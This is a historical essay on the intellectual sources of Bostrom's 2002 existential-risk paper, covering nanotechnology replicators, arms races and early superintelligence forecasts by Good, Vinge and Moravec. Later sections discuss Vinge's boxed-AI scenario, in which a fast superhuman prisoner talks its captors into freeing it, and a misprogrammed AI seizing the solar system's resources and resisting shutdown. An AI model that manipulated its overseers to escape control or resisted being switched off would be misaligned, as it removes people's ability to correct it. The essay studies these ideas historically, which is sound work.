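*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, lists writers from every decade since the 1910s who feared that self-copying machines might get out of control or even displace all biological life. Drexler added a reason to think that engineers might build them. The survey also credits him with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular-scale replicators.

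Drexler thought artificial replicators might outcompete living things. Evolution has to modify existing organisms, whereas engineers can choose tougher materials and design from scratch. Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of 1986 could crowd out real plants and cover the land with inedible foliage. Artificial bacteria that ate anything could spread through the air like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. Nanotechnologists called this the gray goo problem, although the replicators needn't be gray or gooey. Drexler said the name emphasized that replicators able to destroy all life could still be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass, even if they were superior in an evolutionary sense.

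Bostrom makes a similar point about the scenarios he calls "whimpers," in which the most efficient competitors drive out everything worthwhile. He doesn't cite Drexler there, so the similarity may not reflect Drexler's influence.

### Thirty-six doublings

Drexler supposes that a replicator copies itself in a thousand seconds, or nearly seventeen minutes. Each copy also makes copies, so the population doubles every thousand seconds. After *n* doublings there are 2ⁿ machines, so after ten hours, or 36 doublings, there are about 69 billion. If only the original machine made copies, there would be 36 new ones in that time.

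That is still a tiny amount of material. Freitas (2000) estimated in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* that the simplest replicator able to live off the biosphere would contain about 70 million atoms. If Drexler's machines were that size, all 69 billion would weigh roughly a tenth of a milligram, but their total mass would grow to an alarming size over the next twenty hours.

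| Time | Doublings | Machines | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 0.1 milligrams |
| 20 hours | 72 | 5 × 10²¹ | 8 tonnes |
| 30 hours | 108 | 3 × 10³² | 550 billion tonnes |

By Freitas's figures, all living things together contain about 1,100 billion tonnes of carbon. One more doubling would match that.

This calculation puts no limit on growth. Drexler knew the growth couldn't continue, and remarked that the bottle of chemicals in which he imagined the first machine would run dry long before then. The calculation also leaves out the time replicators need to reach fresh material, the energy they use, shortages of particular elements, and the heat they give off. Some bacteria already divide every 15 to 20 minutes, about as fast as Drexler's replicator, and they haven't consumed the Earth. Freitas points out that they can digest only certain foods and need the right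 temperature and acidity. A machine that could consume every kind of living thing would have to be much more versatile.

### Freitas's limits

Freitas was a research scientist at Zyvex, a Texas company that hoped to build assemblers. He wrote his study in April 2000, the month Joy's warning appeared in *Wired*, and cited the warning as one reason a proper analysis was needed. He preferred to call the danger "ecophagy", meaning the consumption of the biosphere.

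Freitas began with the fastest case. If each machine takes time τ to copy itself, a population with starting mass M₀ grows to M₀e^(t/τ) after time *t*. It grows by a factor of *e* rather than 2 in each copying time because he assumed that each finished part would start work before the rest of the new machine was complete. A single replicator weighs about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and the biosphere contains enough carbon to make about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of them. Growing from the first mass to the second takes about 76 copying times. Freitas thought 100 seconds was a reasonable minimum for τ, so this growth could take as little as 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

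Distance would slow the spread of replicators. Drifting on the wind at ten metres per second, they would need about a month to spread around the world from one place, but only six hours if somebody released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites. Distance therefore protects well against a laboratory accident but poorly against a well-organized attack.

Some elements would also run short. Existing designs for molecular machines contained 4 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, compared with about 0.2 per cent in the human body. Waiting for enough sulphur might make copying up to 41 times slower.

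Freitas considered waste heat a more restrictive limit. He assumed that making a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules, so a population that grew too fast would boil or burn its own food. The final doubling alone would have to last nearly two weeks to keep the Earth's surface below the boiling point of water. Replicators that added only about 4°C to global warming would need around 20 months to finish. Freitas thought this was close to the smallest amount of warming that climatologists would notice immediately. Slower replicators might escape notice for longer, but they would take many years, and in that time people could find them by direct sampling and plants might grow back.

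Freitas therefore concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario he examined in time for an effective defence. Some of his assumptions favour that conclusion. Drexler had argued that manufacturing might in theory release only 0.1 megajoules of heat per kilogram, a thousandth of what Freitas assumed. If so, the final doubling could take about a thousand seconds without boiling anything. Freitas set this possibility aside because nobody had a design that could achieve it, and because a machine able to digest all forms of life would probably waste energy.

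The response time is also very short in one of Freitas's own examples. Replicators floating in the air, feeding on carbon dioxide and sunlight, might block out the sun in two days. Instruments would detect the first 1 per cent of dimming only about three and a half hours before total darkness. Freitas proposed a fleet of tiny robots carrying an extremely fine net, which could sweep the whole atmosphere in 24 hours. He noted that the replicators would stop multiplying exponentially once they had used up the sunlight, so the robots could still catch up. But the plan requires somebody to place an 88-kilogram payload at each of a million launch sites in advance.

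### Malice and the active shield

Freitas thought an all-consuming replicator was very unlikely to arise by accident, because designing one would take a long, deliberate effort. Drexler had also worried more about deliberate use than about accidents. A state that developed assemblers first could use them to build a decisive military force with unprecedented speed. If machines could also replace workers and soldiers, a government would no longer need its people and might discard them.

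Replicators could also be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A country would need large factories and rare isotopes to devastate the Earth with bombs, but a speck of replicators made from common elements might be enough to destroy all life. Drexler wrote that this gave a broader context to "extinction as a moral concern". By 1991 he and his colleagues were describing the danger less drastically. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, another chapter of their popular book, warns of "engines of destruction" that could devastate the world as thoroughly as a nuclear war.

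Drexler proposed an "active shield" as a defence, a network of machines that would find and disable dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells attack germs. The shield would be purely defensive, so in principle countries could deploy it without threatening their neighbours. Until such a shield existed, researchers could work in sealed assembler laboratories. Information could go in and out, but any attempt to break one open would destroy the assemblers inside.

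The shield would have to exist before the first serious attack and recognize weapons that its designers had never seen. Drexler hoped that a responsible group of countries would get assemblers first and use their lead to prepare. Preparing would be easier if the lead lasted years rather than weeks.

Freitas later gave three reasons for thinking that prepared defenders would have an advantage. They could build overwhelming numbers of defensive robots beforehand. Their robots could concentrate on fighting, while the attackers also had to reproduce and hide. Destroying a complicated machine also generally takes less time and energy than building one. He admitted that only the advantage of preparation would remain fully effective once the attackers stopped multiplying and turned to destruction. He estimated that defenders would need roughly 10²¹ microscopic robots to inspect every plant and animal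 cell on Earth about once a year. These robots would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts of power, but some would be inside every person's body.

### Gubrud on arms races

Even with an active shield, states with assemblers might still harm one another. Gubrud, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, argued that two roughly equal rivals with this technology would find it very hard to stay at peace. Bostrom dates the paper to 2000, but Gubrud wrote it for a Foresight conference in November 1997. He calls India and Pakistan undeclared nuclear powers, which was true only until May 1998.

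Gubrud used two ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if a country can gain a significant advantage by building faster than its rival. A crisis is unstable if a country can gain a significant advantage by acting first, for example by mobilizing, seizing territory or attacking. In both cases each side has a reason to escalate even if it would prefer peace, because it fears the other side will.

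Self-copying factories would make arms races unstable because production would grow exponentially. Gubrud supposed that a factory system might copy itself in about fifteen minutes, so a country that started one generation late would have half as many weapons as its rival. A delay of one hour, or four generations, would leave it outnumbered sixteen to one. A mature system might turn all the available matter and energy into weapons in a day. Early systems would be slower, but no government would want to wait to find out how much slower its enemy's systems were.

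Crises would be unstable because the resulting weapons would be so numerous and so close together. In the oceans and in space, where neither side could exclude the other, swarms of tiny machines would be in contact everywhere. As their numbers grew, there would be less warning of an attack, and a side that struck at every point at once could destroy much of the opposing force before it could respond.

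Gubrud thought nuclear weapons would still deter an attack until nanotechnology was highly refined. *Nanotechnology and International Security* suggests that deep shelters, mass-produced interceptors and insect-sized saboteurs could then weaken deterrence. Countries might respond by using the factories that made the interceptors to build millions of nuclear warheads. Gubrud expected factories run by advanced artificial intelligence to create the same problem more slowly, even without assemblers.

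He was much less impressed by the exotic weapons people imagined. He thought a self-copying germ that killed people with particular DNA would endanger its makers, would probably be easy to defend against, and wouldn't defeat an enemy whose machines did the fighting. He thought arms control was possible, because inspectors could check that nobody was accumulating enormous stockpiles or preparing factories to make them. But he expected it to last only while countries didn't try to settle disputes by violence. He concluded that armed rivals could not rely on deterrence for ever and would need a common security system.

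### The Foresight guidelines

Foresight had begun writing guidelines for the technology's developers in 1999, and Bostrom cites version 3.7, from June 2000. The guidelines' central principle is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Bostrom writes that engineers can achieve this by avoiding self-replication altogether, keeping the machines in sealed containers, or making them depend on an artificial chemical. They can also design the machines so that almost any mutation stops them working, which would prevent them from evolving.

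Merkle proposed another safeguard, the "broadcast architecture", in which the machines receive instructions from a central computer and carry no complete set of their own. If the broadcast stops, the machines stop copying themselves. Freitas regarded this design as inherently safe.

The guidelines relied on companies and researchers to regulate themselves voluntarily. That might be enough to prevent accidents in responsible laboratories, but it would hardly restrain anybody who wanted to build a weapon. Freitas called for a stronger measure, an immediate international moratorium on experiments with self-copying machines that could forage for themselves. He exempted biological research, which had its own rules, and software simulations.

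### How the danger came to head Bostrom's list

Bostrom's ranking follows this literature closely. He cites Drexler, Freitas and a Foresight briefing titled *Accidents, Malice, Progress, and Other Topics* for the claim that accidents are a smaller concern than malice. He takes from Drexler the idea of the active shield and the point that replicators don't need rare isotopes or conspicuous factories. He takes the two kinds of instability from Gubrud.

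Bostrom probably took some of Gubrud's wording too. Gubrud says we will need "an integrated international security system", and Bostrom recommends "creating an integrated international security system" to prevent arms races. Both also remark that the nuclear arms race happened even though people foresaw it. Bostrom had read Gubrud's paper, and Gubrud commented on a draft of Bostrom's.

Bostrom is more pessimistic than Freitas about defence, but their views are compatible, because Freitas considers defenders who have prepared in advance and have technology as good as the attackers', while Bostrom worries about the period before they are ready. In his example of the laboratory with the first assembler, most of the research is public and designs for dangerous replicators are already on the internet. He predicts that rogue nations, hate groups and eventually "lone psychopaths" would get the technology,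 and that sooner or later somebody would use it to destroy the biosphere.

This story is plausible if cheap assemblers exist and nobody controls them. But to rank this danger first, Bostrom also has to think that assemblers are reasonably likely to arrive before a defence does, and that somebody able to use them will want to kill everyone, including themselves. He doesn't estimate either probability.

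His remedy in the extreme case is also very different from Gubrud's. If a country refuses controls on assemblers, Bostrom would first try persuasion and pressure, then threaten force, and finally attack. He says we should treat even the decision to continue without adequate regulation as an act of aggression. Gubrud had warned that pressure to strike first was one of the main ways nanotechnology would cause war. Bostrom might answer that a short war is better than extinction. That is true if extinction is the alternative, but a government would have to be very confident that it was, based on a threat nobody had yet seen.

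### Whether anyone could build an assembler

Bostrom also assumes that assemblers are possible, and he doesn't mention the chemist Richard Smalley's argument that they aren't. Smalley published it in *Scientific American* in September 2001, while Bostrom was still revising his paper. The criticism was hard to dismiss as ignorance of the field, because Smalley had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon and was one of the best-known supporters of nanotechnology in general.

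Smalley made two objections. A chemical reaction involves several atoms in a space about a nanometre wide, and he thought an assembler would need a separate arm to control each of them. The arms would also be made of atoms, so they wouldn't all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, which he called "sticky fingers", was that an atom might bond to the arm moving it and not come off.

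Drexler and several colleagues replied that he had never proposed a separate arm for each atom. An assembler would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and they would then react through ordinary chemistry. They argued that enzymes and ribosomes already work without fingers, so Smalley's objections couldn't rule out molecular machines in general.

When the two men debated again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley accepted the example of enzymes but objected that enzymes need water, and he doubted that anything like them could make the steel, silicon and other materials Drexler's plans required. Drexler answered that his machines would use rigid parts to position molecules and wouldn't need water or enzymes.

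Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. Smalley defined an assembler's task too narrowly, and ribosomes are good evidence that molecular machines can build complicated things. But ribosomes don't show that a dry, rigid machine could copy itself, let alone do so using a forest as raw material. In a 2006 review, the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet predict reliably how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would be.

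### Later judgements of the danger

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe exponential manufacturing*. They argued that efficient production doesn't require free-living replicators. A desktop-sized factory could contain vast numbers of molecular devices, fixed in place and fed with purified chemicals. It could build another factory when instructed to, but its parts couldn't move around freely, consume natural materials or evolve, so runaway accidents would be easy to avoid.

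Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody might deliberately build a dangerous replicator, and wanted this banned. But they thought it would be very difficult, with little incentive to try, since other weapons would be easier to make and more useful. Their view supports Bostrom's decision to rank accidents below malice. But it counts against his main example of malice, the deliberate release of replicators that eat the biosphere, and makes Gubrud's arms race seem the more serious danger. Treder and Phoenix accordingly begin their list of dangers in *Small Machines, Big Choices* with a fast-moving arms race leading to global war.

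The technology hasn't arrived as quickly as its supporters expected. Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) quotes Phoenix as saying there was "very little doubt" that it would be developed within three decades, and reports that he thought it might take only ten years. No one built an assembler in those ten years. Kosal writes in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the predicted class of weapons that would alter the balance of power "remains to be realized".

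Nanotechnology nevertheless stayed near the top of some lists for several years. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The participants' median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent from nanotechnology weapons, the same as from superintelligence, and 0.5 per cent from nanotechnology accidents. The survey was informal and its respondents had chosen to attend such a conference, but they agreed with Bostrom that deliberate misuse of nanotechnology was a greater risk than an accident.

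Nanotechnology gets much less attention in more recent rankings. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten from artificial intelligence and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. He discusses nanotechnology but doesn't estimate its risk separately. He includes it among the other man-made risks, which he puts at one in fifty combined.

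## Vinge, Moravec and others on superintelligence

Ord ranks artificial intelligence well above nanotechnology, but in 2002 Bostrom placed badly programmed superintelligence only fourth among his bangs and gave it one short paragraph. The paragraph claims that machines will become far more intelligent than people, and that such a machine could destroy us if someone gave it the wrong goal. These claims have different histories. Bostrom cites seven works for the first, most of them about whether and when such machines will arrive. He cites only Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, for the second.

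### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the classic argument that machines would overtake us in intelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965), he imagined a machine that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

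Good had published most of this argument three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He suggested starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. If engineers could build that, they could probably build one with the intelligence of a baby at many times the cost, and a baby Newton for only a little more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow. In a note, he refers to his earlier remarks from 1951 and 1959.

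The argument shows that machine intelligence could keep improving, but not that it would improve quickly. Each improvement might be harder to make than the last. Good also recognized that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but he thought this was unlikely. In 1962 he guessed that this process of improvement would happen in 1978. By 1965 he said only that it was more likely than not to happen within the twentieth century.

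Good also worried about conflict between machines. He wanted there to be only one eventually, under United Nations control. If America and Russia each built one first, he thought the two machines might hold a summit conference and decide to join together.

The 2002 paper doesn't cite Good, but Bostrom had probably seen Good's famous passage, because he cites Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which quotes it at length.

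### Vinge's singularity

Vinge wrote the essay for a March 1993 symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He thought Good had described the runaway correctly but hadn't faced its most disturbing consequences. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity, a point at which our models of the future stop working. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s in a conversation about accelerating technology, though Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. Vinge compared people with other animals to explain why the Singularity would be different. Animals can invent things, but often no faster than natural selection does. People can try out possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems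 thousands of times faster. A mind that could run these mental trials at far higher speeds might leave us as far behind as we have left the animals.

He described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- People might become so closely connected to computers that the combination counted as superhuman.
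- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and the steady improvement in hardware was Vinge's main reason for expecting success within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if success came before 2005 or after 2030.

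Drexler had also expected superhuman machines, but he thought people could confine them physically or build rules into them, and examine their results before using them. Vinge disagreed, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. In one of the captors' days, the prisoner would have more than 2,700 years to think. Sooner or later, the prisoner would find some "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

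The machine in this example thinks like a human, only faster. Vinge called this weak superhumanity. He expected strong superhumanity to be different in kind, arguing that a dog's mind wouldn't arrive at human insights even if it ran at high speed for a thousand years. If a fast mind could escape, a strongly superhuman one should be able to escape more easily.

The captors could protect themselves by ignoring the prisoner's advice, but then they'd have little reason to keep a prisoner. Vinge similarly argued that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competitors would build the more dangerous models. He thought laws against such machines would also fail, because they would only ensure that somebody else got them first. His arguments about rules and laws depend on competition, so they would be much weaker if all the builders answered to one authority,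 as Good had hoped.

Vinge considered human extinction possible but perhaps not the most frightening outcome. He suggested that superhuman minds might keep human-level ones as components, using some only to process signals, and compared this to how people treat animals.

Vinge had hoped that improving human intelligence would be safer than building machines, but he found he couldn't promise that. An enhanced person would still have instincts from millions of years of deadly competition, while somebody might design a machine without them. Bostrom raises a similar fear about a human mind with superhuman power in his "shriek" scenario of an upload taking over the world. He cites Hanson on uploads for this scenario, not Vinge, so the similarity may not reflect Vinge's influence.

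### Moravec's retina

Vinge relied on Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) for the trend in hardware. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had been trying since the early 1970s to calculate how powerful a computer must be to do what a brain does. He took a part of the nervous system that does a job computers can also do, measured how much computing power the job required, and scaled that up to the whole brain.

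In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, for his calculation. The retina detects edges and movement before sending signals to the brain, and programmers had written software that detected them for robots. Moravec measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

1. The retina makes about a million edge and motion detections for each image and handles about ten images a second, which comes to 10 million detections a second.
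2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 10 million × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
5. Matching the brain therefore takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

The fourth step is the weakest, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. The sizes are also approximate. In a version that the Foresight Institute later quoted, Moravec says the brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina's processing circuitry, and rounds the answer to the same 100 million MIPS.

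The brain has about 100 billion neurons, so the estimate works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each one. Moravec admitted that this probably wasn't enough to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He assumed that very efficient programs could reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without imitating every cell.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement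 of that fraction, and if Deep Blue had needed three times the power, a tenth might have seemed just as plausible.

Over the years, Moravec changed both his estimate of the brain's computing power and the kind of computer he expected to match it. He gives the history in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| Forecast | Operations per second needed | Computer | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
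| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10 trillion | A $10,000 machine | 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot* (1999) | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Between the two books, he raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain tenfold and cut the computer's price tenfold, yet the predicted date hardly changed. One reason is that computing had been getting cheaper faster than he had expected. Exponential growth also makes such dates less sensitive to errors. If computers double in power every 18 months, a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain changes the date by only about five years.

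The predicted date depends more on how quickly computing power doubles. By Moravec's account, AI programs typically had about 500 MIPS available in 1998, which was 1/200,000 of the brain's computing power. Closing that gap takes nearly 18 doublings, which would last until about 2016 if power doubled every year, as it did in the late 1990s, or until about 2033 if it doubled every two years, as it did in the early decades after the Second World War.

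### Whether hardware was the obstacle

A computer as powerful as a brain isn't necessarily intelligent. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence and once Moravec's adviser, thought existing computers were fast enough and that researchers were missing fundamental ideas. If he was right, no one could use graphs of computing power to predict when those ideas would come.

Moravec replied that abilities had appeared in robots as computers became fast enough to support them. A program could follow a white line with 1 MIPS, guide a cruise missile with 10, and follow a road with 100. Progress had seemed slow because the computers available to AI researchers had stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computers had become much cheaper, but more research groups were sharing the money. When researchers got faster machines in the 1990s, their programs improved rapidly at reading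 text and recognizing speech.

This is reasonable evidence that slow hardware had held the field back. But Moravec's examples are mostly about perception, and steering a vehicle is very different from designing a better computer. He seems to have allowed some extra time for this. He expected home computers to have suitable hardware before 2030, but in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that robots with that much computing power would start to rival human intelligence only by 2050.

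### Bostrom's estimate of 1998

Four years before his paper on existential risk, Bostrom (1998) made the case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* for expecting superhuman artificial intelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century. That August he sent a definition of superintelligence to the extropians' mailing list. *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998) requires a system to be far ahead of humans in science, wisdom and social skills, which clearly excludes Deep Blue. A superintelligence could run on a computer, a network or an enhanced brain, and it need not be conscious.

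Bostrom treated Moravec's figure of 100 trillion operations a second as optimistic, and also considered a much higher one, 10¹⁷, which would be enough to simulate each neuron separately. Moravec's figure assumes that programmers can replace groups of neurons with more efficient code. Bostrom pointed out that they might not be able to do so until they had built and studied a whole artificial brain, which would be too late to help with the first one.

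Moravec wanted to know when a computer as powerful as a brain would be cheap enough to compete with human workers, while Bostrom was interested in the first such machine, which could be a very expensive supercomputer. Bostrom calculated that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁷ operations a second in about 2015 if their power doubled every 12 months, and in about 2024 if it doubled every 18 months. Moravec's figure is a thousand times smaller, so supercomputers would reach it about ten doublings earlier, in roughly 2005 or 2009.

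The forecasts for hardware have held up fairly well. The fastest supercomputers reached 10¹⁷ operations a second between 2016 and 2018. In 2025 Nvidia began selling a $1,999 graphics card that can do about 10¹⁴ operations a second, though only on simple arithmetic done in parallel.

### Doubts at the time

Many experienced AI researchers thought all of these dates were far too early. Moravec reports that they scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and considered a few centuries more believable.

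Specialists also disagreed about how much computing power the brain has. Vinge describes a 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak. Making up that difference would take 33 doublings of computing power, or about fifty years at 18 months each, and there was no guarantee that the doublings would continue.

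Vinge took seriously the possibility that designing more complicated chips would become too difficult, so that hardware would stop improving and no machine would ever wake up. People might remember the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Bostrom would count that as a disaster if it permanently prevented humanity from becoming posthuman. He calls it "technological arrest" and lists it among the crunches, though he doesn't cite Vinge there.

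Other critics doubted that machines could think at all. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human understanding involves something no computer can do. If so, there might be tasks at which people would always be better. The philosopher John Searle argued instead that a machine could appear to understand something without really understanding it, as Harris (2022) explains in *The History of AI Rights Research*. Searle's objection matters much less for our safety than for deciding whether a machine has a mind, because a machine that only appeared to understand engineering could still build dangerous things.

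In 1998 Hanson collected responses to Vinge in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, one of the seven works Bostrom cites on superintelligence. Hanson doubted that greater intelligence would lead to runaway growth, because people usually make the easiest improvements first and find later ones harder. Max More, a founder of the extropian movement, argued that very intelligent machines would still have to work through slow people, companies and institutions to get things done in the physical world.

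These objections are more damaging to Bostrom's bang scenario than doubts about the date are. He says a badly programmed superintelligence might annihilate us, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power" to do so. If machines improved gradually and in many places at once, a badly programmed one would face others almost as capable, and people would probably have learned from smaller mistakes first. The danger is greatest if one machine pulls far ahead before anyone notices what is wrong with it.

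Bostrom also contributed to the 1998 discussion. He distinguished three ideas that people often combined under the word "singularity": extremely rapid technological change, the creation of superintelligence, and a point beyond which nobody can predict anything. He thought superintelligence was likely but saw little reason to believe in total unpredictability. His later paper depends on some predictability, because it sorts posthuman futures into shrieks and whimpers, which would be pointless if we could know nothing about them.

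### The machine that did as it was told

Most earlier warnings were about machines that would stop obeying. Harris quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 compared intelligent machines to slaves. Wiener argued that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but the more intelligent the slave is, the more he will insist on doing things his own way. Good's hope for a docile machine and Vinge's prisoner are also about whether a machine will be willing to obey.

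In Bostrom's example, someone tells a machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine obeys by turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, which kills the person who asked. The death results from an instruction that didn't mention keeping people alive, rather than from malice or rebellion.

Bostrom describes the error as elevating a subgoal to the status of a supergoal. An agent wants a supergoal for its own sake, and a subgoal only because it helps to achieve a supergoal. People normally want mathematical problems solved because the answers are useful or interesting. If the programmers make the solution itself the supergoal, the machine has no reason to stop when continuing would harm the people who wanted the answer.

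This vocabulary comes from Yudkowsky. Bostrom refers readers to Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI 0.9* (2001), and cites it again when he suggests that a "friendly superintelligence" might govern the posthuman world. Yudkowsky's solution was to make friendliness towards people the machine's only supergoal. The machine would then want to solve a problem only because doing so was friendly, and would reject a plan that killed everybody because it would defeat the purpose of solving the problem. This deals with the solar-system calculator, but friendliness must then be defined correctly, and a mistake there could be just as serious.

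In June 2001 Yudkowsky released a later version called *Creating Friendly AI*, which includes what he calls the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe. An AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, turns the solar system into computing material and exterminates humanity in the process. Bostrom tells the same story without naming the problem. He doesn't say where he got the example, but the shared plot and vocabulary, along with the citation, make Yudkowsky the most likely immediate source.

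The story may be older than either of them. Many people credit it to Marvin Minsky, another founder of artificial intelligence. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, in its third edition (2010), says Minsky once suggested that a program for solving the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. It doesn't give a date for the suggestion.

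Minsky had expressed the general worry about wrong goals by 1984, in an afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*. He warned that when we let a servant choose how to carry out our wishes, we may discover too late that it has misinterpreted them. Wiener had made much the same point in *Science* in 1960, writing that if we can't interfere with a machine once we have started it, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. So this worry is at least as old as Good's published argument about the intelligence explosion.

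A machine able to rebuild the solar system would probably understand that nobody wanted it to, but understanding what people want wouldn't give it a reason to do it unless its goals already included doing what people want. A human assistant shares most of our purposes without anyone specifying them, but the programmers of the first superintelligence couldn't take that for granted. This argument depends on the machine pursuing a fixed goal with great determination, and Bostrom's single paragraph doesn't show that engineers would build such a machine.

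The danger of wrong goals also depends on the intelligence explosion. Somebody can switch off an ordinary computer that has a badly chosen goal. A machine clever enough to prevent that could become an existential risk, and Good and Vinge explain how a machine might become so clever. But people could expect superintelligence without worrying about its instructions. Vinge mostly feared that we couldn't control it, and Moravec welcomed machines as humanity's successors.

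### Bangs, shrieks and an early start

Bostrom puts superintelligence in several places in his typology. The machine that turns the solar system into a calculator is a "bang" because it kills everyone. "Flawed superintelligence" is a "shriek", and its entry is a single sentence about a badly programmed machine that takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given. Presumably some form of posthumanity survives in that case, but with most of the valuable possibilities closed off.

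In another shriek, a small group of people might control the first superintelligence, choose its goals and use it to form a world government. This could happen without a programming mistake. The machine would work as they intended, and the future would reflect only their values. Good's plan for one machine under the United Nations would reduce the risk of a war between machines, but it would make it extremely important who controlled that machine.

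Bostrom gives very little credence to the version of the danger most familiar to the public, a conventional war between people and robots of roughly human ability. He mentions it only in a note, where he says it is common in the mass media and cites the engineer Kevin Warwick's *March of the Machines* (1997) as a defence of it.

Despite its dangers, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early. He thought it could advise us on policy and, by speeding up work on nanotechnology, shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence against them. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, he thought, unless it was important to reach superintelligence through uploads, which nanotechnology would make much easier. Good had opened his 1965 paper by writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent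 machine", but the similarity doesn't show that Bostrom took the idea from him.

Bostrom's reason for not waiting is that we will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. That is true if nobody can prevent superintelligence for ever, as Vinge also believed, but the size of the danger may depend on when superintelligence arrives. If the problem is choosing the right goals, a later start would give people more time to work out what those goals should be. Bostrom doesn't weigh that time against the years of exposure to nanotechnology that an early start would avoid.

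## The extropians and transhumanists

Since the mid-1990s, Bostrom had been discussing the future online with people who called themselves extropians or transhumanists. They commonly wanted superintelligence to come early, and they hoped that technology would free people from ageing, stupidity and eventually biology. Their hopes shaped his idea of what humanity stood to lose, and one of them, Robin Hanson, developed arguments that appear in several parts of the typology. Some critics think that Bostrom also took eugenic assumptions from this circle.

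### A magazine, a mailing list and an association

Max More, a British philosopher, moved from Oxford to Los Angeles in 1987 to do a doctorate. He had already helped set up a cryonics organization, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in case future medicine can revive them. The magazine *Extropy* first appeared in 1988, and More and Tom Bell later founded the Extropy Institute, which ran the extropians' mailing list. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy, and More defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. By 1998 his *Extropian Principles* included perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism and an open society.

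The extropians discussed artificial intelligence, uploading, nanotechnology and "idea futures", which are betting markets on claims about science and the future. In the first note to the 2002 paper, Bostrom suggests that the odds on such a market could serve as our best estimate of a risk. He concedes that it would be foolish to bet on human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings.

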